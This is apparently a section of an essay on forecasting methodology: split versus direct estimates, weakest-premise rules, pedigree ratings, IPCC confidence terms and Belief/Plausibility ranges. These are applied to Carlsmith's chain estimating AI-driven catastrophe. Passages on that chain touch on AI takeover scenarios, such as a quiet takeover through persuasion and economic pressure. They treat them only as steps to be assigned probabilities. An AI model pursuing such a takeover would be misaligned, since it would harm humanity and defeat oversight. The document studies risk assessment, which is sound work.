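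The structure also differs from that of a chain estimate. The calculated number was already a probability for the whole event, and the judgements could raise or lower it. In Carlsmith's chain, measuring the first step gives no information about the probability of the later ones, and each judged probability can only lower the product.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) compared direct and split probabilities on problems with known correct answers, using the same averaging formula as in the football example. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent; their two answers differed by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Among models with many large differences, the more accurate method varied. Gemini 3.8 Flash was usually closer to the truth when it split the question, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had smaller average errors when they answered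 directly.

A large difference between the direct and split answers was still a useful warning. For every model, direct answers that clearly disagreed with the split answer were, on average, at least twice as far from the truth as those that nearly matched it. The two methods also gave different results in Bates's survey, where the average direct answer was higher than the product of the average answers for the steps. That difference is a reason to distrust at least one of the two figures, but it doesn't show which one.

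### Choosing the parts

These comparisons also depend on who picks the parts. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) asked AI models to name the factual questions on which forecasts of an event would disagree, then generated many forecasts and identified the real disagreements. For basketball games, the questions the models named matched those disagreements less often than a random shuffle would, even though the models had read all the scouting reports the forecasts would draw on. In a forecast about whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt, the obvious question is whether it has enough cash, but if every forecast makes the same assumption about cash, the disagreement must come from something else, such as how much weight to give a rival's recent bankruptcy.

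To find which step needs better evidence, an analyst should therefore compare several complete forecasts, as the table of Carlsmith's reviewers allows, rather than only ask one forecaster in advance. The finding comes mostly from small models, and larger ones may predict their disagreements better.

The way an analyst divides the possibilities also influences the probabilities people give. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) found that people's answers drift towards equal probabilities for all the listed events, such as a third each when there are three. For a step that either happens or doesn't, the drift would be towards 50 percent, and Soares thought this was partly responsible for Carlsmith's low total.

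### Does supplying some true values help?

To isolate the value of using measured values for some steps, an experiment would need at least two groups that split the estimate into the same parts. One would guess every part, and the other would receive the true values of some parts and guess the rest. A third group could guess the total directly. None of the experiments above makes this comparison.

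MacGregor and Armstrong's splits for Argentine immigration and bank failures both included the US population, which people misjudged by typical factors of 1.97 and 1.42. If supplying the correct population had removed errors of about that size, the error ratio for immigration would have fallen from 46.8 to roughly 24, still about five times that of a direct guess. For bank failures, it would have fallen from 19.5 to about 14, compared with 10.5 for a direct guess. Knowing the population would probably not have made either split more accurate than a direct guess, because most of the error came from the other parts. MacGregor and Armstrong mention that Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and Conquer?*, gave participants the population, and that those participants found the parts easier to estimate than the whole. MacGregor and Armstrong do not report how much supplying the population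 improved accuracy.

In one experiment with AI, splitting estimates into factors made them less accurate. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested small open models on questions whose answers range over many orders of magnitude. The models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, much as MacGregor and Armstrong had expected of people. But when the models listed factors and a computer multiplied them, the average error rose by 0.54 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3.5, and the share of answers wrong by more than a factor of 100 rose from 52 to 67 percent. Fortuna and Bertalanič suggest that the models chose the wrong factors, which correct multiplication could not fix, and that a product of several bad guesses can be further off than one bad guess.

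Adding a fixed list of reference values further multiplied the error by about 1.9. These were general constants, and often not the ones a question needed, so the result doesn't show that accurate values for the right factors would do harm. Fortuna and Bertalanič suggest retrieving a reference value for each factor as a next step, but they did not test this. They also did not test large models or models that reason at length.

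*LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of estimation questions in two versions, one with all the relevant facts and one with none, but tests only the version without facts. A researcher could use the collection for a better test by supplying half of the facts and comparing the results with those from both versions.

Testing whether split forecasts beat direct ones takes many questions. The forum post on decomposition suggests that four forecasters could produce 70 forecasts, some split and some direct, in under six hours. With 500 questions, Bosse and colleagues could barely distinguish a 0.009 improvement in the Brier score from chance. With 70 equally noisy questions, the improvement would have to be about 2.7 times as large to be equally distinguishable.

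### From almanacs to unprecedented events

Researchers can measure errors exactly on almanac questions, but these questions differ from a forecast of AI catastrophe in ways that affect whether splitting helps. The parts of an almanac question are all facts about the present world, which people often know something about from everyday life. Someone who has never thought about the national output of athletic shoes still knows roughly how often people buy a pair. Nobody has similar experience of the world in which Carlsmith's fifth step would happen.

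The largest gains from splitting in Oregon also came from questions on which direct guesses were wrong by factors of 30 to 90. If the true risk of AI catastrophe is 5 percent, a guess can be at most 20 times too high, but it can be too low by any factor. MacGregor and Armstrong thought people might have the same trouble estimating very small numbers as very large ones. Their example was an American's one-in-100-million chance of dying of botulism in the next year. None of their ten questions had an answer that small, so the experiment did not test whether splitting improves estimates of tiny risks.

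We can still compare Carlsmith's chain with their conditions. The total is certainly hard to estimate. It is less clear that the parts are easier, since the superforecasters and the reviewers differed by a factor of ten on the fifth premise. The chain also seems unlikely to meet the requirement that errors not be strongly correlated, given how much the reviewers' answers to different premises rose and fell together.

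Short chains about AI whose outcomes will be known within a year or two could bring forecasters closer to the real problem. Forecasters might estimate how likely it is that a company will release a model with a certain ability, that criminals will then use it in an attack, and that the damage will exceed some amount. With enough chains, researchers could give some forecasters measured values for the first step and see whether their estimates for the whole chain improve. This would test whether people can properly imagine that earlier steps have succeeded, which almanac questions never require.

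## Whether a mixed chain is a hybrid or a judgement

Until somebody runs that test, an analyst who multiplies measured steps by guesses has to describe the result without knowing how much the measurements helped. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people tend to trust a risk more when it is given as a number, even a guessed one, because probabilities usually come from some grounded method. Calling Carlsmith's 5 percent a "hybrid estimate" would add to that trust. But if a chain's result depends mostly on measured steps, calling it a judgement would understate the evidence behind it.

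An analyst could base the label on the worst-supported step or on how much of the uncertainty comes from opinion. The analyst could also rate each step separately instead of using a single label.

### The weakest premise

Scholastic logicians taught that the conclusion always follows the weaker part (*pejorem sequitur semper conclusio partem*). The textbook chapter *Rules of the Syllogism* explains that this maxim concerns the form of the premises, not the evidence for them. If one premise is negative, the conclusion must be negative. If one premise covers only some things of a kind, the conclusion can't cover all of them. For example, if every whale is a mammal and some animals in this bay are whales, then some animals in this bay are mammals, but the premises don't establish whether the rest are.

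Later philosophers applied a similar idea to the strength of evidence. Walton (1992), in *Rules for Plausible Reasoning*, discusses Nicholas Rescher's rule that a conclusion that follows from several premises is at least as plausible as the least plausible of them. Walton explains that this suits a debate because someone who resists a conclusion attacks the weakest premise, and has no reason to find the conclusion more plausible than that premise. A sceptic of Carlsmith's argument can likewise accept every measurement METR has published and still reject his overall estimate, because there is no evidence that would require them to accept 40 percent for step 5.

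Walton also shows that the rule fails for coin flips. Two flips each have a probability of one half of landing heads, but the probability that both do is a quarter. A chain estimate multiplies its steps for the same reason. The rule can therefore describe only how well supported the result is, not how likely the event is.

Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, holds that an argument justifies its conclusion as strongly as its weakest premise or inference, however many premises there are. If justification worked like probability, a hundred independent premises, each 99 percent likely, would support their conjunction only to 37 percent. His counterexample is an engineer who readily calculates the size of a girder from a hundred measurements. The example fits a chain of events less well, because one slightly wrong measurement changes the girder only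 a little, whereas one false premise in Carlsmith's argument means the catastrophe does not happen.

The weakest-premise rule is also too blunt as a label for chain estimates. Under it, a chain with one guess gets the same label as a chain with five, although replacing a guess with a measurement can narrow the range considerably. One opinion that a probability lies between 0.9 and 1 would turn an otherwise measured estimate into an opinion, even though that step has little effect on the result. The rule also doesn't account for the upper limit that a measured step sets, which is grounded even if every other number is a guess.

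Applied strictly, the rule would make every estimate an opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that no model can calculate the probability that it is wrong, so anyone who allows for that possibility has to guess how likely it is. This applies to estimates of asteroid risk as well as AI risk.

### The share of the uncertainty

The variance share avoids most of these problems because it is a matter of degree. In the four-step example, the two opinion steps account for 98 percent of the variance, so we could call the estimate 98 percent judgement. Adding an opinion step with little uncertainty would barely change that figure. An analyst can calculate the share for any chain whose steps have error bars.

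But the result depends on what people say about their own uncertainty, and it can move in the wrong direction:

| Log spread of each grounded step | Log spread of each opinion step | Variance share of the opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% |

In the third row, the estimate now looks 80 percent grounded only because the person giving the opinions has become very confident, without anyone learning anything new. In the last row, the estimate also looks less like an opinion, because the measurements have become much worse. The variance share helps locate the stated uncertainty, but an analyst who used it to judge quality would reward overconfident experts and bad instruments.

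Comparing each step's share of the variance can also miss an important step if the people surveyed agree on it. Premise 6, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, accounted for at most 4 percent of the variance among Carlsmith's nine reviewers. But replacing his own 95 percent for that premise with the superforecasters' 40 percent would cut his overall estimate from 5.1 to 2.2 percent.

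### A rating for each step

Climate scientists face a similar problem, because many of their findings depend on other findings. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) advises scientists who write assessments for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). It separates likelihood, which is a probability, from confidence, which has five levels from "very low" to "very high" and reflects the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Writers should give an event a probability only if their confidence in it is high or very high, and they shouldn't use "about as likely as not", which means 33 to 66 percent, to express a lack of knowledge. In a chain estimate, that would rule out giving a step 50 percent just because nobody knows anything about it.

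Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to evaluate and report the certainty of a conditional finding separately from the certainty of the findings it depends on. For example, scientists can be very confident that losing a large ice sheet would raise sea levels by metres, but much less confident about whether it will be lost by a given date. A reader who sees only a combined probability can't tell which part is in doubt. Separate ratings also help keep readers from overlooking a severe, well-understood consequence because its cause is uncertain.

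Under this guidance, when evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should say so and not give a probability. At least steps 3 to 5 of Carlsmith's chain fit that description, so the chain would have no total. This would be honest, but a government deciding how much to spend on AI safety would have to combine the ratings itself, probably less carefully than Carlsmith did.

The NUSAP system keeps the number and attaches a rating to it. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Costanza, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1992), in *Assessing and Communicating Data Quality in Policy-Relevant Research*, use the example of a marksman with a faulty sight to explain why a spread is not enough. The shots may land close together but far from the bullseye. Similarly, experts can agree closely on a wrong probability.

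The pedigree consists of three scores from 0 to 4:

| Score | Theory | Data | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Established theory | Controlled experiments | All but cranks |
| 3 | Theoretical model | Historical or field data | All but rebels |
| 2 | Computational model | Indirect measurements | Competing schools |
| 1 | Simple correlations | Educated guesses | Embryonic field |
| 0 | Assertions | Pure guesses | None |

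Adding the scores and dividing by 12 gives a grade between 0 and 1. Costanza and colleagues applied this method to a forecast from the 1980s that the Earth would warm by between 1.6 and 4.5 degrees over 40 years. They wrote the forecast as 3 degrees, plus or minus 50 percent, and scored it 2 on each of the three scales, for a grade of 0.5.

Costanza and colleagues also tried to carry grades through a calculation, which estimated what an acre of Louisiana wetland is worth. Adding up fishing, trapping, recreation and storm protection gave about $170 a year. They added about $500 for the value people place on the wetland's existence and possible future use. This figure was rough, drawn from studies of other places, and its grade was only 0.2. The total was about $700, with a grade of 0.3. A second method, based on the solar energy the wetland captures, also gave about $700, with a grade of 0.5.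 Because the two independent methods agreed, they gave the average a grade of 0.6, higher than the grade of either method.

That agreement is weaker than it looks, because most of the first total came from the rough $500 figure. Without that figure, the two methods would differ by a factor of four.

Costanza and colleagues converted the wetland's yearly value to a lump sum by dividing it by a discount rate of about 5 percent, which had a grade of 0.4. They give the result of a multiplication or division the lowest grade among its inputs, so the final figure of roughly $15,000 also got 0.4. This is the weakest-premise rule again, and rating each step separately avoids that rule's faults only if nobody combines the ratings into one grade for the product.

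A better use of the grades is to compare them with each step's influence on the result. Van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues did this in *Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment* for solvent fumes from paint in the Netherlands. They plotted each input's contribution to the variance against the strength of its evidence. The estimate was 52,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 15 percent, though the error bars behind that range were experts' opinions. The most troublesome input was the assumed solvent content of imported paint, which had weak evidence and a large influence. The amount of thinner used by amateur painters had even weaker evidence, but they did not single it out as important.

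This corrects the weakest-premise rule, because a poorly supported input may hardly affect the result. It also corrects the variance share, because a large contribution is less worrying if the evidence behind it is good. Van der Sluijs and colleagues warn, from their study of an energy model, that a poorly understood process may also be poorly modelled, and that a better model might show that it matters more. The same warning may well apply to premise 6 in Carlsmith's chain.

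### Three chains compared

The table gives pedigree scores for the main steps of an asteroid estimate, SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks and Carlsmith's chain. Each score is a judgement, and changing one by a point moves the grade by 0.08.

| Chain | Step | Theory, data, acceptance | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | How often large asteroids strike | 3, 3, 3 | 0.75 |
| Asteroid | Whether a strike ruins harvests worldwide | 2, 2, 3 | 0.58 |
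| Asteroid | Whether civilisation then collapses | 0, 1, 2 | 0.25 |
| Ransomware | The AI model's benchmark score | 1, 4, 3 | 0.67 |
| Ransomware | Attacks and damage without AI | 1, 2, 2 | 0.42 |
| Ransomware | What the score implies for real attacks | 0, 1, 1 | 0.17 |
| Carlsmith | Step 1, capabilities | 1, 2, 2 | 0.42 |
| Carlsmith | Steps 2 to 5 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.25 |
| Carlsmith | Step 6, whether it is a catastrophe | 0, 0, 2 | 0.17 |

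The asteroid estimate is the usual example of a well-grounded existential risk, but records and physics can support it only as far as ruined harvests. Whether civilisation would then collapse depends on food stocks, governments and trade, and the same kind of question makes AI estimates so uncertain. If the chain includes that step, the weakest-premise rule puts the asteroid estimate in the same class as AI estimates.

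An analyst's opinion can contribute a small or large share of the variance in a mixed chain, even when the physical evidence is the same. Suppose the physical steps together have a log spread of 0.7, and an analyst thinks the chance of collapse is somewhere between 50 and 100 percent. The opinion then contributes about 7 percent of the variance, and we could fairly call the estimate grounded. A more optimistic analyst might put the chance anywhere from 1 to 100 percent, with each order of magnitude equally plausible. The opinion would then contribute 78 percent.

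For ransomware, opinion affects every factor. Touzet and colleagues stress that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not measurements of risk, and they list validated mappings from laboratory tests to real-world risk as future work. In SaferAI's pilot study, experts who imagined the same benchmark score gave answers with a log spread of about 0.3. If the score had a measurement error of 0.1, opinion would account for 90 percent of the variance in that step.

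| Chain | Weakest premise | Variance share of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid, up to ruined harvests | Grounded | 0% |
| Asteroid, up to the collapse of civilisation | Opinion | 7 to 78% |
| Ransomware with AI | Opinion | About 90% in the step tested |
| Carlsmith's six steps | Opinion | 85 to 98% |

The methods' results differ most for asteroids and are nearly the same for Carlsmith. His figures in the last row come from the reviewers' answers and are calculated as if step 1 were fully measured, which it was not. It would therefore be misleading to call his total a hybrid. It is a judgement, and better data on AI progress have so far informed one of its inputs.

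The ransomware model's total is mainly a judgement, but the separate ratings show that parts of the model are useful on their own, which a single label would hide. For example, a reader who rejects the experts' views on AI can still use the estimate of damage without AI.

### What a sceptic has to accept

Whether a mixed chain is called a hybrid or a judgement matters most when a government wants to act on its estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state must justify restrictions on its citizens, whereas someone who publishes odds for a horse race owes nobody an explanation. In a liberal democracy, they write, the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The need for justification is greatest if a policy is expensive and burdens some people more than others. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which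 would ask companies and researchers to give up a present benefit because of a speculative risk. They don't object to forecasting AI catastrophe as research, or to companies using the forecasts for their own decisions.

They also suspect such forecasts are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe may be more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules can also push forecasts up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0 percent to something that happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the upper end of a range. None of this measures the size of a bias or explains why superforecasters gave such low numbers.

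Forecasters reply that officials already act on predictions, which are usually worded vaguely. "Unlikely" can mean 5 percent to one reader and 30 percent to another, while two people who state numbers at least know whether they disagree. With numbers, each of them can also work out how to react to news. Suppose someone puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 10 percent and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that AI will first help someone shut down the US power grid for a day. If that happens, they can consistently raise their estimate to 12.5 percent at most, because they largely expected it. Someone who gave the shutdown a 1 percent chance could consistently raise their estimate by up to a hundredfold.

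They also point out that forecasters have tracked some events well without a good reference class. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34 percent in mid-December 2021, 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February. The invasion began on 24 February, about two weeks after Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". But this is one success, on a question that was settled within months, whereas only the early steps in Carlsmith's chain could be settled in time to correct anyone's estimates.

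A better argument for the chain is that it shows where people disagree. Nobody could have learned from the totals alone that the superforecasters and Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed mainly about his last three premises. Knowing this helps a debate, but it doesn't justify the guesses, since a sceptic who knows exactly where they are can still reject them.

That demand also applies to a government that does nothing because it considers the risk negligible, since it too is relying on an estimate that reasonable people can reject. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument counts against using unsupported numbers to justify costly restrictions, but it doesn't show that the risk is small or that cheap precautions must meet the same standard of proof.

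Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm requirements for events they consider unacceptable. A regulator can ask an engineer to show that a reactor withstands a specified accident even if they disagree about how likely the accident is. AI developers can't yet offer comparable guarantees, because a model's internal workings come from training rather than part-by-part design. AI policy therefore depends unusually heavily on probabilities that are hard to justify.

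### An explicit model with judged inputs

In 2023 a modelling project turned Carlsmith's chain into an interactive program. Users set a slider for each premise, compare their answers with the reviewers' and see the resulting probability of catastrophe. They can also inspect any of the program's roughly 150 parts.

Its builders hoped that an explicit model would help opponents talk to each other, as one had in a dispute over disused oil platforms off California. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and public agencies had argued for decades. After they began working with a shared model, 20 of 22 organisations supported the same plan, which became state law. But nobody can inspect a conflict with future AI systems the way engineers can inspect an oil platform.

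The program's structure is explicit, but its main inputs are opinions. It also combines the chain's estimate with "outside views", such as how often past predictions of catastrophe came true, and users choose how much weight to give each. If the six steps give 5 percent and the outside views give 1 percent, the weighted average is 4 percent when the steps count three times as much and 3 percent when both count equally. People who discussed the model at a workshop recommended equal weights, which gave the outside views more influence than the default setting did. They could not have used data to determine which weighting was right. The program also treats the uncertainties in the six steps as independent, although the reviewers' answers were correlated across steps.

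Making the structure explicit still exposed flaws. The workshop found that step 4, a trillion dollars of damage, fits badly with a quiet takeover through persuasion and economic pressure. It was also unclear whether money spent on defence should count towards the trillion. Step 3 was ambiguous too. Even if safe systems are hard to build, careful developers might have some and use them for protection, which would change the probabilities of all the later steps. Several participants wanted to split step 3 into the chance that someone builds a dangerous system and the difficulty of building a safe one. These corrections improve the definitions of the steps but provide no evidence for their probabilities.

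One of the builders defended mixed models in general with two examples. Epidemiologists used equations for the spread of COVID-19 and had to judge how the public would respond, and analysts of a possible war over Taiwan would use war games and experts. By this reasoning, an AI model should calculate the technical steps and use judgement for the political ones. The comparison with COVID-19 supports the method but not the reliability of its results for AI, because epidemiologists could compare their forecasts with new case numbers every week and see within a month whether they had misjudged the public.

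### Keeping the unknown part separate

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes not turning ignorance into a probability. He imagines a six-sided die of which we have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank, and asks how likely the next throw is to show a star.

We know that one side of the die has a star, so the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, which Lohn calls the Belief. We also know that two sides are blank, so the chance is at most 4/6, which he calls the Plausibility. Someone who assumes that the three unseen sides resemble the three seen ones will say 1/3. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from what we don't know about the die, and it would disappear if we could see every side.

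For a catastrophe, Lohn suggests asking experts for three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that it will happen (C), their certainty that it won't (N), and their ignorance. Belief is C, and Plausibility is 1 − N. The ordinary probability ignores the third number:

probability = C / (C + N)

An expert with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance gives a probability of 25 percent. So does one with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and an ignorance of 0.996. The first claims to know the odds, while the second knows almost nothing, and a survey that collects only probabilities can't distinguish them. Lohn therefore wants officials to also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

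Reporting both Belief and Plausibility suits a mixed chain because it keeps the measured steps from making the guessed ones look more precise than they are. Suppose data had confirmed Carlsmith's 65 and 80 percent for the first two steps and we knew nothing about the other four. Belief, the lower bound, would be 0, and Plausibility, the upper bound, would be 52 percent, the product of the two measured probabilities.

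The range also grows quickly as steps multiply. If every step is like a throw of a different half-seen die, the chance of a star every time is:

| Steps | Belief | Probability, if unseen sides resemble seen ones | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 3.7% | 30% |
| 6 | 0.002% | 0.14% | 9% |

With six steps, the top of the range is about 4,000 times the bottom. A buyer can't use such a range to decide whether insurance that costs 5 percent of the possible loss is worth the money. The range also doesn't show whether the steps share an error. It is 0.5 to 30 percent whether we throw three separate half-seen dice or the same one three times. But if each unseen side independently has a one-third chance of bearing a star, the probability of three stars is 3.7 percent with three dice and 5.7 percent with one, because a die with many stars raises the chance of a star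 on every throw. The insurance is therefore worth buying only when the same die is thrown each time.

A danger can also have a high Plausibility just because nobody has studied it, since Plausibility is 100 percent whenever nobody has found evidence against the danger. Lohn expects that the large numbers might motivate more aggressive policy on AI, but they are a poor guide to which danger deserves funding, because Plausibility is higher when less is known.

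The analyst must make further choices when combining experts' answers. In one of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe. If they assign the remaining percentage to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32 percent. If they assign it to certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the combined Belief is 3 or 4.2 percent, depending on how the analyst treats the conflict. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange results, and that Belief and Plausibility are as hard to elicit accurately as probabilities. He mainly aims to make communication clearer rather than to improve accuracy.

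An analyst who needs a single number for a decision can report it next to the range. In the example with two confirmed steps, Carlsmith would write that the probability of catastrophe by this route is at most 52 percent based on the measurements, and 5 percent once he includes his judgement of the other four steps. A reader who distrusts his judgement could then replace those four estimates and keep the 52 percent limit.
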